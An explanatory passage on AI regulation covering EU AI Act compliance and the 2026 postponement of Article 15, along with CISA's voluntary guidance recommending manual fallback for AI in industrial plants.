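Most makers of Annex III systems will check their own compliance before sale. For products under Annex I, the check forms part of the existing approval procedure, which may involve an independent body. National authorities can investigate systems on the market. Under the Act, makers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

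### Voluntary guidance for industrial plants

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance recommends a fallback much like the Simplex design. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they switch. Staff should keep practising manual operation and learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. Where possible, a plant should send data out to an AI system so that the system does not need a permanent connection into the plant's network. When buying equipment, operators should ask which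 AI features it contains and insist on being able to switch them off.

This advice would protect a plant even if the model's outputs were poor, but the document states that following it is voluntary, and no authority checks whether operators comply. The agencies also acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, not industrial plants. Binding US rules tend to cover particular products. For example, the FDA requires security evidence for new medical devices, and California requires permits for robotaxis.

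### The postponement in Europe

Article 15 is not yet binding. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed it by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for products under Annex I. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for Annex III systems on risk management, data and human oversight remain the same. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect on August 2, 2026. The amendment also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview from the ALFIE research project.

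In July 2025, European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the package that contained the delay because they saw it as a retreat from existing protections.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the delay for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give Brussels more time. Her objection is reasonable even to someone who wants strict rules, because companies that consider Article 15 too vague or too costly will face much the same text in 2027 unless regulators use the extra months to settle what "appropriate" means.

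The delay may also exempt some systems permanently, because the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet Article 15 for it, although the system could remain in use for many years.
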